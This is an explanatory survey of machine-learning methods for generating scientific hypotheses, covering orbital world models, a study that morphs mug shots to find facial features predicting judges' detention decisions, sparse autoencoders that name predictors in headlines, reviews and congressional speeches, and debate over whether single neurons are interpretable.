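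Vafa and colleagues take the opposite view, that Kepler's model predicted orbits but could not explain them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) treats a law's depth as a matter of degree. It counts Newton's laws as deeper than Kepler's, and its criteria include how many phenomena a law covers, how many other laws it unites and whether it supports reasoning about what would happen if things were different.

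That seems the most sensible view. Kepler's laws should hold for every planet, and an egg-shaped orbit would refute them, so they partly meet the definition of an explanatory theory. But they have less of what Deutsch calls reach. If a second star passed close to the solar system, Newton's law would predict how the orbits change, while Kepler's laws would stop being true. The Keplerian network has even less reach. Probes can read the ellipse of a particular orbit from its activity, but the network doesn't contain a statement that all planets move in ellipses.

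### Replies from later in 2026

Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, show that gravity and a spring-like force that grows in proportion to distance can fit the same measurements exactly. If both give an acceleration of 1 at radius 1, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves identically under either force, so no recording of that orbit, however long or precise, can reveal which force is acting. At radius 2, however, gravity gives an acceleration of 1/4 and the spring-like force gives 2. If an experimenter releases the planet from rest there, the two predicted distances differ by about 0.14 after 0.4 units of time.

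Yuan and Liu conclude that what a learner can recover depends on which experiments are available, whatever network it uses. This supports the proposal by Posner and colleagues that models should suggest experiments. A lack of suitable experiments does not explain the transformers' failure, however, because their training data included orbits of many sizes and shapes, which a spring-like force would not have fitted.

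In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to add physics while keeping the bins and the usual training on the next position. In one version, the transformer also had to predict the planet's angular momentum during training, which stays constant along an orbit (the modern form of Kepler's equal-area law). Across five training runs, the average squared error of the predicted positions fell from 0.86 to 0.14 square AU. The model did not use the extra training target when forecasting, so the position predictor itself had improved.

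Another version received the distances and relative motions of the bodies as inputs. Its error was 0.063, compared with 0.203 for a similar transformer without these inputs. But its predicted orbits conserved angular momentum less well, so in these networks too, better forecasts can come with less faithful physics.

They also repeated a form of the force test, fine-tuning each transformer on 25 known forces per orbit. They scored the direction of the predicted force from −1 to 1, where 1 means exactly the right direction. The ordinary transformer averaged 0.337. The best version, which used positions relative to the star and had to predict how its own internal activity for each body would change from one step to the next, averaged 0.544. A force pointing 57 degrees off the direction of the star would score about the same. The improvement is clear, but it comes from a single training run of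 each transformer, and the predicted forces are still far from Newton's.

All these experiments had a known law to compare with. *Distilling neural networks into equations to predict planetary instability* (2026) addresses a problem without one, predicting how long a system of planets will last before their mutual gravity disrupts it. Newton's law governs every step of the motion, but nobody has a short formula for the time until disruption. The researchers trained a network to predict this time and used PySR to turn the network into equations, much as Lemos and colleagues had done.

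The equations made useful predictions but were hard to interpret at first. By comparing shorter and longer versions, the researchers could see how the equations combined several rough predictors of instability. They could not tell whether these terms correspond to known phenomena in planetary dynamics or are convenient approximations. The equations predicted instability too late on average for systems that broke up early and too early for many that lasted longer. The researchers attribute this bias to the difficulty of predicting instability with simple equations. They offer the equations as a target for further theoretical work.

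## Judges' detention decisions and the features people named in mug shots

Researchers who train a network to predict judges' decisions have no known formula, like Newton's law, to compare it with. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) sets out a procedure for turning a black box's predictions of human behaviour into a hypothesis that people can state and test. Its example is how American judges decide, within a day or two of an arrest, whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. By law this decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another crime. The wait usually lasts two to four months, and time in jail can affect a defendant's livelihood and the chance of a guilty plea.

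### How much a face predicts

The researchers used 51,751 arrests from the North Carolina county that includes Charlotte. Judges there detained about 23% of defendants. The researchers trained one model on facts such as age, gender, current charge and criminal record. They trained a second model, a neural network, only on the pixels of the mug shots.

Ludwig and Mullainathan say that the face explains between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in whom judges jail. The higher figure comes from AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing. The mug-shot network alone had an AUROC of 0.625, and a weighted average of the two models had 0.780, so the photograph accounts for 0.125 of the 0.280 gained over guessing, or 44.6%. The lower figure comes from R², where the photograph's share is 0.03 out of 0.11, or about 27%.

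The face accounts for a large part of the predictable variation in judges' decisions, but only a small share of the variation is predictable. The two models together explained only 11% of all the variation, and the face explained about 3%. Judges are inconsistent, and they also hear things that the models' data leave out, such as the police account of the arrest.

The network predicts the judge's decision rather than the defendant's future behavior. Reading criminal tendencies from faces would be phrenology, which scientists abandoned long ago. But judges might be using the face as a reasonable guide to risk, and released defendants with a higher predicted chance of detention did have more new arrests. To check, the researchers compared how strongly the predicted chance of detention was related to judges' decisions and to new arrests.

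- When a defendant's predicted risk of a new arrest was 10 percentage points higher, judges detained 6.1 points more often.
- When the mug-shot network's prediction was 10 points higher, judges detained 7.0 points more often.
- If judges used the face only as a guide to risk, 10 points on the network's scale would therefore have to go with about 11 more points of risk. Among released defendants, it went with 6.1.

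A defendant's face predicts new arrests only about half as strongly as would be needed to justify its influence on judges' detention decisions. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that the judges are making mistakes. They can't be sure, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, and because the police, who decide whom to arrest, may also react to defendants' faces.

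The network's predictions might still have reflected what psychologists already knew, so the researchers collected data on every known influence they could think of: age, gender, race, skin tone, and how attractive, competent, dominant and trustworthy the person looked to online workers. They also asked people to guess which of two real defendants a judge had jailed. Together, these influences and guesses explained 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions, and gender alone explained 19.5%.

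At least some of the remaining 78% was new information, because the network's predictions were still useful after the researchers took the known features into account. A 10-point increase in the network's prediction still went with a 6.2-point increase in the detention rate, compared with 7.0 points before.

When people guessed which of two defendants was jailed, they were right 51.4% of the time, barely better than chance. But the defendants in each pair had the same gender and race and similar ages, so people couldn't use gender, the network's best predictor.

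### Changing a face until the prediction changes

An attribution map did not help identify what else the network had learned. The researchers tried one on a network that estimated age from mug shots, and the map highlighted almost the whole face, because almost every part of a face changes with age. Even a more selective map would not have shown whether a wider jaw, for example, raises or lowers the prediction.

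Comparing real photographs doesn't work well either. Suppose faces vary in 20 yes-or-no features and judges respond to only one. Two faces picked at random differ in about ten of the 20, so a person who compares a jailed defendant with a released one will see many differences that didn't affect the judge's decision. It would be easier to compare two versions of the same face that differ only in whatever affects the prediction.

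The researchers made such pairs by counterfactual morphing, which shows how a face would have to change to raise or lower the network's prediction. It uses a generative adversarial network, which is two networks trained against each other. The generator G produces images, and the other network is trained to distinguish them from real mug shots. After training, G turns a list of numbers z into a realistic face G(z), and a small change in z changes the face slightly. Morphing then takes four steps.

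1. Pick a random z and generate the face.
2. Run the mug-shot network m on it to get a predicted chance of detention, m(G(z)).
3. Calculate which small change in z would raise the prediction fastest, and make that change:

$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha \nabla_z\, m(G(z))$$

4. Repeat until the prediction is high enough. Then go back to the original face and subtract instead of adding, to get a version with a low prediction.

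The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of steepest increase, and α is a small number that sets the size of each step. With the generator, each step produces another plausible mug shot, whereas changing the pixels directly soon produces an image that doesn't look like a face. In one example, the predicted chance of detention was 13% for one version of a man's face and 41% for the other.

The morphs can only show features that the generator can produce. If it had never learned to produce scars, for example, no morph would reveal whether the mug-shot network responds to them.

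The researchers first tried the method on age, where they knew the answer. They told participants only that the two faces in each pair differed in some hidden way. With feedback, participants picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

### Why the researchers did not name the features

The two economists decided not to interpret the detention morphs themselves because of what they call the Rorschach test problem, after the test in which a psychologist shows people inkblots and asks what they see. Researchers with plenty of ideas about judges might find a hypothesis in any pair of faces, and nobody could then tell whether it came from the network or from them.

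Earlier studies relied on researchers to interpret the algorithm. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes Ludwig and Mullainathan's alternative as using the wisdom of crowds.

Fifty-four online workers each saw 50 pairs of morphed faces, guessed which person was more likely to go to jail, and learned the right answer after each guess. They earned five cents for each correct guess. At first they did little better than chance, but after 30 pairs they were right 67% of the time, and they eventually reached nearly 70%. No judge had ever seen these artificial people, so the right answers came from the network. The participants had therefore learned to predict the network's output, which is a different skill from predicting judges' decisions.

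Participants then described the differences in their own words. Common words included "shaved", "cleaner", "moustache" and "scruffy". Three research assistants who didn't know the study's findings sorted the comments into categories, and a comment counted only if at least two of them agreed on its category. Nearly 40% of participants had mentioned how well-groomed the person looked. This agreement didn't depend much on which images they had seen. Among people who had seen mostly different pairs from someone who named grooming, 31% named it too.

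Participants could still have agreed on a feature that the network did not use. To test this, the researchers asked 343 other people to rate nearly 33,000 real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale. Each standard deviation increase in grooming was associated with a predicted chance of detention 1.74 percentage points lower.

The researchers next looked for a second feature, which meant making morphs that differed in predicted detention but not in grooming. They trained a new network on pairs of defendants, one jailed and one released, who had the same grooming score. They also matched the pairs on skin tone, which is correlated with grooming. Because grooming didn't differ within a pair, the network had to use other features to distinguish the two defendants. The researchers couldn't hold grooming constant directly in the morphs, because artificial faces had no grooming ratings and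 a program's estimates of grooming were too inaccurate.

The researchers showed the new morphs to 52 participants, who used words such as "wider", "rounded" and "jaw". About 22% described what the researchers call a heavy face. Ratings of real photographs again confirmed the link, with predicted detention falling 2.17 points for each standard deviation increase in the rated heaviness of the face.

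According to Ludwig and Mullainathan, the procedure should work for any behaviour recorded often enough to predict, if the data are something like images, text or price charts and a program can generate realistic new examples. It could suggest which features of an X-ray lead doctors to misdiagnose patients, but it could not explain why American presidents use nuclear weapons, because there are too few cases.

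### The size of the two effects

Judges really did release well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants more often. The table compares these differences with others in the same data.

| Groups compared | Difference in detention rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Highest and lowest quarters by the mug-shot network's prediction | 20.4 |
| Men and women | 10.2 |
| Least and most heavy-faced quarters | 7.0 |
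| Least and most well-groomed quarters | 5.5 |
| Violent and nonviolent arrests | 4.8 |
| Darkest and lightest quarters by skin tone | 4.3 |

The rows for appearance and violence aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that a tidy beard matters more than the crime. The appearance rows compare the extremes and leave out the middle half of defendants, whereas the violence row divides all defendants into two broad groups. "Violent" also covers offences of varying seriousness.

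The evidence linking heavy faces to detention decisions is also stronger than the evidence for grooming. Before adjustment, each extra point on the nine-point grooming scale was associated with a detention rate 2.0 percentage points lower. Adjusting for the known features and for heavy faces reduced this difference to 1.0 point, which was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The difference for heavy faces barely changed, from 2.3 to 2.2 points.

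The overall result is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers set aside 19,009 cases and did not use them until the journal had accepted the paper. When they repeated the main analyses on these cases, the findings were similar. But the cases came from the same county, so they provide little evidence about judges elsewhere.

Grooming also affected the dating-site network that Sullivan discusses, which was a reason to doubt the theory about hormones. In the study of judges, it is a legitimate finding because the question is what judges react to, and they can see how well groomed a defendant is.

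### Correlation, cause and bail

Both features could stand for something else that judges notice. A defendant may look dishevelled because of drugs, mental illness or poverty, and any of these could influence the judge directly. The two features still predicted detention after the researchers adjusted for drug arrests and for people's ratings of how mentally ill or well-off each defendant looked. But a stranger's guess from a mug shot is a poor measure of income.

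This matters more than usual because the researchers counted defendants as released only if they went home on a promise to return or paid bail within three days. A defendant who couldn't raise the money counted as detained, even if the judge had been willing to release them on bail. The network may have partly learned to predict who can pay. If so, the link between grooming and release would resemble the asthma rule, a real pattern in the data that reflects something other than what it seems to.

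To look for a causal effect, the researchers ran an experiment in which online participants played the judge. Each participant saw pairs of artificial defendants, with a charge and a criminal record for each, and chose which one to detain. The researchers had morphed the faces at random to look better or worse groomed or, in a separate version, more or less heavy. Participants were more likely to detain the defendants who looked worse groomed and, in the other version, those with less heavy faces. Because the changes were random, they must have caused the difference in choices. There was also no hearing, so well-groomed defendants couldn't have gained by speaking better or acting more confidently.

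The effects were small, at 1.3 percentage points for grooming and 1.9 for a heavy face, even though the two faces in a pair differed by about four standard deviations. The result for grooming narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Changing one feature of a face also tends to change others slightly. The participants were not judges, so the experiment shows that such an effect is possible, but not that it happens in court.

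Other researchers have edited images to measure the effect of a feature they had already chosen. In *Visual Polarization Measurement Using Counterfactual Image Generation*, Mosaffa, Rafieian and Yoganarasimhan (2025) use a program to add a smile to a photograph of a politician with a neutral expression, leaving the rest of the picture unchanged.

*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes a system in which one language model proposes hypotheses about a data set and another tests them statistically. If the tests suggest that a third factor explains a result, the first model must refine that hypothesis before moving on to unrelated ones. The first model is told to base its ideas on reasonable assumptions about the subject. But morphing starts from a pattern that already predicts behaviour, so it can lead to ideas that nobody would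 have thought reasonable beforehand.

### Did experts already know?

People who work in the courts may already know about a pattern that is new to economists, so Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 staff members at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide whom to detain. Apart from race, none of them mentioned appearance. After looking at pairs of real mug shots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face, but other features came up more often.

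The staff were much better than the online workers at guessing whom judges had jailed. In a sample of 360 guesses, they did about as well as the network, with an R² of 0.0165 against 0.0166. Combining their guesses with the network's predictions gave an R² of 0.0338, slightly more than the sum of the two. The combination would have added very little if both relied on the same cues, so the staff evidently see something different, which nobody has named either.

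With only 15 people, this is weak evidence that the hypotheses are new. Many people, if asked directly, would probably say that looking tidy helps in court. The heavy-face hypothesis is more surprising and has stronger statistical support.

### What stayed unnamed

The two new features and all the known ones together explain about 27% of the variation in the network's predictions, up from 22%. Some of the remaining variation is error, but much of it helps predict judges' decisions. After controlling for every named feature, a 10-point increase in the network's prediction is still associated with a 5.8-point increase in the detention rate, compared with 6.2 points without the two new ones. Most of the network's ability to predict judges' decisions therefore remains unexplained.

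Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest repeating the procedure to find a third feature, a fourth and so on. Each round needs pairs of defendants who match on everything found so far, and such pairs get harder to find as the list grows. The researchers don't know how many rounds are possible.

The names may also misdescribe what the network learned. Many of the participants' words were about shaving, moustaches and hair length, and "well-groomed" is broader than any of these. If the network responded mainly to beards, people might still reasonably describe its morphs as scruffy or neat. Raters also did not agree closely on what the term means. Two people's grooming scores for the same photograph had a correlation of only 0.14, so the researchers averaged about 11 scores for each photograph in the test set.

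People's ratings of how heavy a face looked helped to predict judges' decisions even after the researchers had accounted for the network's own prediction. The raters must have been responding to something in the faces that the network had missed or measured badly. This is direct evidence that "heavy-faced" does not exactly describe what the network found, but it also makes the feature a better hypothesis about judges.

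The researchers accept another limitation of relying on people, which is that participants can only name what they already have a concept for. A procedure like this could not have produced the idea of gravity or probability, however clearly the pattern showed in the images.

### What a theory of the judges would need

People can test the statement "Judges are more likely to release heavy-faced defendants" and apply it to new settings, for example by checking whether parole boards do the same. This is why Ludwig and Mullainathan insist on statements that people can understand. But the statement doesn't explain why judges would behave this way. It is also easy to vary, in Deutsch's sense. If participants had said that thin faces did better, the researchers would have collected ratings of thinness and tested them the same way.

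Judges may take neatness as a sign of a settled life. If so, neatness should matter less when the file already shows that the defendant has a job and a permanent address. Judges may also find a heavy face less threatening. In that case, it should matter more for violent charges than for unpaid fines. The researchers tested one such explanation, that "heavy-faced" simply means "baby-faced", a look that earlier studies had linked to lenient judgements. Ratings of how baby-faced the defendants looked did not account for the effect.

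Economists have sometimes used an algorithm to develop something closer to a theory. Liang describes a study in which an algorithm predicted people's behaviour in simple games better than the leading economic models. The researchers examined the games where the algorithm was right and the economic model was wrong, and used them to write a new model. This was easier than it would be for judges' decisions, because economists already had a model to correct.

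The first step is to find out whether defendants' appearance affects judges' decisions in a real courtroom. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that defendants in Chicago appear at detention hearings by video and the court has changed the size of the screens. If the face itself influences judges, its effect should be weaker when the picture is smaller or further away. Researchers could also offer randomly chosen defendants help with grooming before they go into court.

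## News headlines and speeches: naming predictors with sparse autoencoders

Ludwig and Mullainathan needed new morphed faces and a new group of participants for each feature they named. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) automated a similar search for features of text. Their program takes texts with a known outcome, such as headlines and their clicks, and produces 20 short statements about what predicts the outcome, for about a dollar.

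The program works on text embeddings. A neural network called an embedding model turns each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The lists are useful for prediction, but people can't read them. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each list in terms of features that people may be able to name.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Like the autoencoder in the pendulum example, a sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which converts the input into a new list of numbers, and a decoder, which is trained to rebuild the input from that list. The pendulum's autoencoder compressed its input into two numbers, but a sparse autoencoder can have more features than its input has numbers. Only a few of those features can be active for any one text. This restriction suits headlines because each one covers only a few of the many subjects found in a large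 collection.

For an embedding x, the version that Movva and colleagues used computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where z is the list of feature activations and x̂ is the rebuilt embedding. The W's are tables of weights and the b's are offsets, and training adjusts both. TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU replaces any negative value with zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones. Other versions drop TopK and add a penalty to the error, λ times the sum of the activations, so that every active feature has a cost.

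Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and the autoencoder has three features, of which only one may be active. The offsets are zero, and the features' directions are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). For the embedding (3, 4), the encoder computes 3 for A, 4 for B and 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 for C. It keeps only C, the largest, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), with no error. For the embedding (0.5, 3), the values are 0.5, 3 and 2.7, so the encoder keeps B. The decoder returns (0, 3), and the squared error is 0.5² = 0.25. Training adjusts the directions until such errors are small on average.

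The formula doesn't require features to match human concepts, but many do. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) lists examples, including headline features for protests, cats and "how to" questions, and a feature for speeches in Congress that responded to people named Katie or Kathryn.

### From a feature to a tested sentence

Once the autoencoder is trained, the program goes through three more steps.

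1. It selects features. A regression predicts the outcome from all the features, with a penalty that pushes most of their weights to exactly zero. The program adjusts the penalty until 20 features are left.
2. It describes them. The language model GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate a feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and proposes a concept that only the first ten contain. It makes three proposals. A cheaper model then looks for each proposed concept in 200 more texts, and the program keeps the description that best matches the feature.
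3. It tests the descriptions. The cheaper model marks which held-out texts contain each concept, and a new regression predicts the outcome from these marks alone. A hypothesis counts as significant if chance would produce so strong a link less than once in 400 tests.

The last step doesn't use the autoencoder at all, so a hypothesis has to succeed as a sentence.

Movva and colleagues also prove a limit on how much predictive power a feature can lose when a description replaces it. Let S(Z) be the difference in the average outcome between texts that activate the feature and texts that don't, and let S(Ẑ) be the same difference between texts with and without the described concept. For an outcome between 0 and 1,

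$$S(\hat{Z}) \ge S(Z) - \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0], \Pr[Z=0])}$$

Precision is the share of texts with the concept that activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that contain the concept. Suppose S(Z) is 0.16, and the feature and the concept each occur in 5% of texts. If precision and recall are both 95%, δ is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05, so the description keeps a difference of at least 0.10. If they are both 80%, δ is about 0.21, which is larger than S(Z), so the theorem no longer guarantees any difference, which is why the test on held-out texts is essential.

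### Headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches

Movva and colleagues tried the method on three collections.

- Upworthy, a website known for attention-grabbing headlines, had shown visitors randomly chosen headlines for the same article. The task was to tell which of two headlines got the higher click rate.
- Yelp supplied restaurant reviews, and the task was to predict the star rating.
- The speeches came from the US Congress of 2005 to 2007, and the task was to predict the speaker's party.

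They compared it with three other programs. BERTopic sorts the embeddings into clusters, and a language model names each cluster. NLParam trains a neural network to predict the outcome and has a language model name some of the network's neurons. HypoGeniC shows a language model examples with their outcomes and asks it for hypotheses. Each program proposed 20 hypotheses per collection. The table gives how many were significant, then the accuracy of all 20 together.

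| Method | Headlines (AUROC) | Reviews (R²) | Speeches (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 15 (0.69) | 15 (0.76) | 15 (0.70) |
| NLParam | 5 (0.66) | 11 (0.58) | 8 (0.65) |
| BERTopic | 1 (0.62) | 12 (0.65) | 10 (0.64) |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (0.65) | 12 (0.78) | 5 (0.68) |

In total, 45 of the 60 hypotheses from the sparse autoencoder were significant, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for the other methods. HypoGeniC predicted the reviews slightly better, but some of its best hypotheses almost restated the question. One was that the reviewer "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience". The autoencoder's hypotheses were about more specific things, such as food poisoning and dishonest business practices. But they overlapped, since six of the 15 significant ones for reviews were about staff or service.

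The researchers limited NLParam and HypoGeniC to 20,000 texts in this comparison because both methods have a language model read every training text. Running either on all 200,000 training reviews would have cost over $500 and taken 78 hours, compared with about $1 and 20 minutes for the autoencoder method. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, discussed in the section on judges, has since reported that its system of two language models found more valid hypotheses than the autoencoder method at every size of data set.

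Headlines that mentioned being surprised or shocked won their comparisons 16 percentage points more often than other headlines. Headlines that asked the reader a question won 12 points less often, and those about efforts that help a community won 16 points less often. Each of these is a weak predictor alone, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.56.

Because Upworthy assigned headlines at random, the wording must have caused any differences in clicks beyond chance. But Upworthy didn't vary surprise separately from the rest of the wording, so a headline that mentions surprise may also be longer or more personal than its rival. To isolate the effect of surprise, an editor would have to write pairs of headlines that differ only in whether they mention it.

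Some of the hypotheses added to what researchers already knew. An earlier study had listed 300 phrases that distinguish the parties in Congress, and counts of these phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61. Movva and colleagues generated 100 hypotheses for the speeches, and adding the 33 that were significant raised the AUROC to 0.74. The hypotheses are also easier to interpret than the phrases. The earlier study listed "oil companies" as a Democratic phrase, which doesn't show whether Democrats were praising the companies or attacking them, whereas the corresponding hypothesis is that the speaker criticises them.

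### A correct description of a proxy

The strongest sign of a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent". Speeches containing it were 30 percentage points more likely to come from a Republican. The description is accurate, and the pattern held in speeches the program had not seen. But members use the phrase to get routine business through, and in those years Republicans controlled both chambers and therefore handled much of the scheduling. The phrase is probably a sign of being in the majority rather than of holding Republican views. Similarly, some signs of a Democratic speaker, such as criticising government policies, may be typical of any party in opposition.

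Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) mention a similar case in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*. Talk of national parks predicts a speaker's party because public land is unevenly distributed across the states, although parks are not an inherently partisan issue. They changed the selection step so that researchers can name a covariate, a known factor whose influence they want to remove. These invented numbers illustrate this, with type of speech as the covariate.

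| Type of speech | Republican speeches | With the phrase | Democratic speeches | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 50 | 5 (10%) | 50 | 5 (10%) |
| Procedure | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| All | 130 | 53 (41%) | 70 | 17 (24%) |

Republicans use the phrase more often overall, but only because they give more of the procedural speeches, where it is more common. Within each type of speech, the parties use it equally often. Xu and colleagues remove this false signal by subtracting the average for each type from both the feature and the outcome before selecting features. They also give more weight to rare types so that common ones do not dominate.

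They first tested this on artificial collections with planted answers, scoring hypotheses from 0 to 1 by how closely they matched those answers. When the relevant type of text was rarest, the new method scored 0.73 and the ordinary one 0.39. The subtraction fails if a pattern points in opposite directions in different groups. For those cases they offer a second method, which scored 0.60 against 0.48.

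The evidence from real texts is more limited. Two scholars of American politics rated hypotheses about the speeches for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Hypotheses found only by the new method averaged 3.25, and those found only by the ordinary method averaged 2.75, but the first average comes from just two hypotheses, about the economy and border security. In transcripts of maths lessons, the ordinary method linked the quality of teaching to language that enforces compliance. The new method, adjusted for classroom management, instead linked it to teachers prompting pupils to explain concepts to one another.

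Procedural talk remained prominent in both lists for Congress. That would make sense if such talk marks the majority party, because the majority would then use it more often even among procedural speeches. Researchers can't subtract the effect of majority status in these data because every Republican was in the majority. To do so, they would need speeches from a Congress that Democrats controlled. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't identify which covariates matter, correct for missing ones or show that a pattern is causal.

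### Poor results on known concepts

Sparse autoencoders did poorly in other tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared two kinds of classifier on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. One kind learned from a language model's internal activity, and the other from a sparse autoencoder's features for the same activity. According to Peng and colleagues, the classifiers that used the features did no better, even when examples were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled.

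Peng and colleagues also describe an evaluation by Wu and colleagues that used 500 concepts. Four simpler methods, including asking a language model, detected the concepts better than a sparse autoencoder. Wu and colleagues then tried steering, or changing a model's internal activity so that its answers include a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Turning up the autoencoder's matching feature worked less well than asking for the concept in the prompt. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoder research lower priority.

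In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether the usual tests distinguish good autoencoders from bad ones. They built artificial data from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder to recover them. When all directions were equally common, three of the types recovered almost none, although their reconstructions accounted for about 67% of the variation. The TopK type, which Movva and colleagues used, recovered 99.9% of the directions.

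In a more realistic version, some directions were much rarer than others. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other types recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. A list of hypotheses from a sparse autoencoder may therefore leave out rare concepts, even ones that predict the outcome well.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on the activity of real language models while keeping some parts of the autoencoders at or near their random starting values. These autoencoders did almost as well as fully trained ones.

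| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Do descriptions predict when a feature is active? | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Can one feature detect a given concept? | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Can editing features change one fact and leave others alone? | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The closest match came from a version that could still learn a fair amount, because each feature's direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. A direction at that limit combines 0.8 of the starting direction with 0.6 of a perpendicular one set by training. When the directions were completely fixed, the editing score fell to about 0.6. These autoencoders still detected concepts about as well as trained ones, perhaps because some of their tens of thousands of features match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing the tests and are not giving a verdict against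 sparse autoencoders.

Their result is less of a problem for hypothesis generation than for claims about what a language model computes. If a hypothesis about surprise predicts clicks on new headlines, it doesn't matter whether the feature that suggested it was learned or random. Chance matches are a problem, though, when researchers test the features themselves. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, tests about 10,000 features at once, before describing any of them. At the usual 5% level, that would give about 500 false findings if no feature had a real effect. Carlson's procedure instead lets researchers pick a number, such as ten, and limits the probability of that many or more false discoveries. Carlson also warns that ready-made descriptions of features are usually poor for texts unlike those the autoencoder was trained on, and has a language model write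 new ones from the texts under study.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues reply that the negative results and the successes come from different kinds of task. In detection and steering, the researcher names the concept in advance and can choose from many other methods. A sparse autoencoder is at a disadvantage here because its reconstruction is imperfect, so its features carry less information than the activity they came from. In hypothesis generation, the researcher is trying to find the concept, and a sparse autoencoder provides the list of candidates this requires, long enough to include the right one and short enough to search.

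Their other main example is a study of how a language model writes rhymes. The first line of a couplet ended in "grab it". The researchers looked at which features were active before the model began the second line, and found one for "rabbit", the word that would end that line. The model had planned the rhyme ahead, which the researchers confirmed by intervening on its activity. Without a list of active features, they would have been unlikely to test for the word "rabbit".

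Peng and colleagues use "unknown" to mean that the researcher doesn't know which concept answers the question, though the concept itself may be familiar. People already understood surprise, for example, and the new finding was that it predicts clicks. A language model can only describe a feature in terms it already has, so the method has much the same limit as asking participants to describe the mug shots.

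The argument is persuasive about hypothesis generation, where a comparison directly supports it. Peng and colleagues report that selecting numbers from the embeddings without an autoencoder gave worse hypotheses. But the argument rests on few successes, and Peng and Movva developed one of the two main ones themselves. They accept that it gives little reassurance to someone who cares mostly about tasks like steering.

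The line between the two kinds of task is also blurry. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) studied a known concept, whether a machine wrote a text. They kept only features whose descriptions predicted their activity with a correlation of at least 0.7, and trained a simple classifier on them. On texts like those in training, its AUROC was 0.969, compared with 0.998 for an opaque network. On an unfamiliar collection, it scored 0.953 and the network 0.856. However, the classifier's features came from an ordinary language model. Using features from the opaque detector itself gave a score of 0.824, so making that detector readable did not fix its weaker performance on unfamiliar texts.

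### Do single neurons mix unrelated concepts?

Researchers became interested in sparse autoencoders because they believed that people could not interpret a network's neurons, the individual units that make up its layers. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) that neurons are not natural units for people to understand, because many respond to unrelated inputs. Other researchers challenged this belief in 2026.

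A standard example was a neuron in an early image network that responded to both cat faces and car fronts. In the essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that both contain a pointed V shape. The same neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and rounded shapes have the opposite effect, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

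Cammarata also examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases. Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that about 90% of these cases have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in GPT-2 XL, an older model, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in 2023 but now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500.

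In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi calls this work important but warns against reading it as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, because the figures are not comparable. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still look mixed. Nanda also worries that people may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it.

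Other evidence supports Cammarata's view. Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model's activity as sparsely as a sparse autoencoder does. They used the neurons directly to trace which parts of a model produce its output.

If these researchers are right, people looking for hypotheses could skip the autoencoder and use a language model's own neurons as candidates, though they would still have to select, describe and test those neurons. The image neuron also shows why the description needs its own test. Someone who saw only pictures of cats and cars could have said the neuron responds to "cats and cars", which fits those pictures but misses the flames and the foxes.

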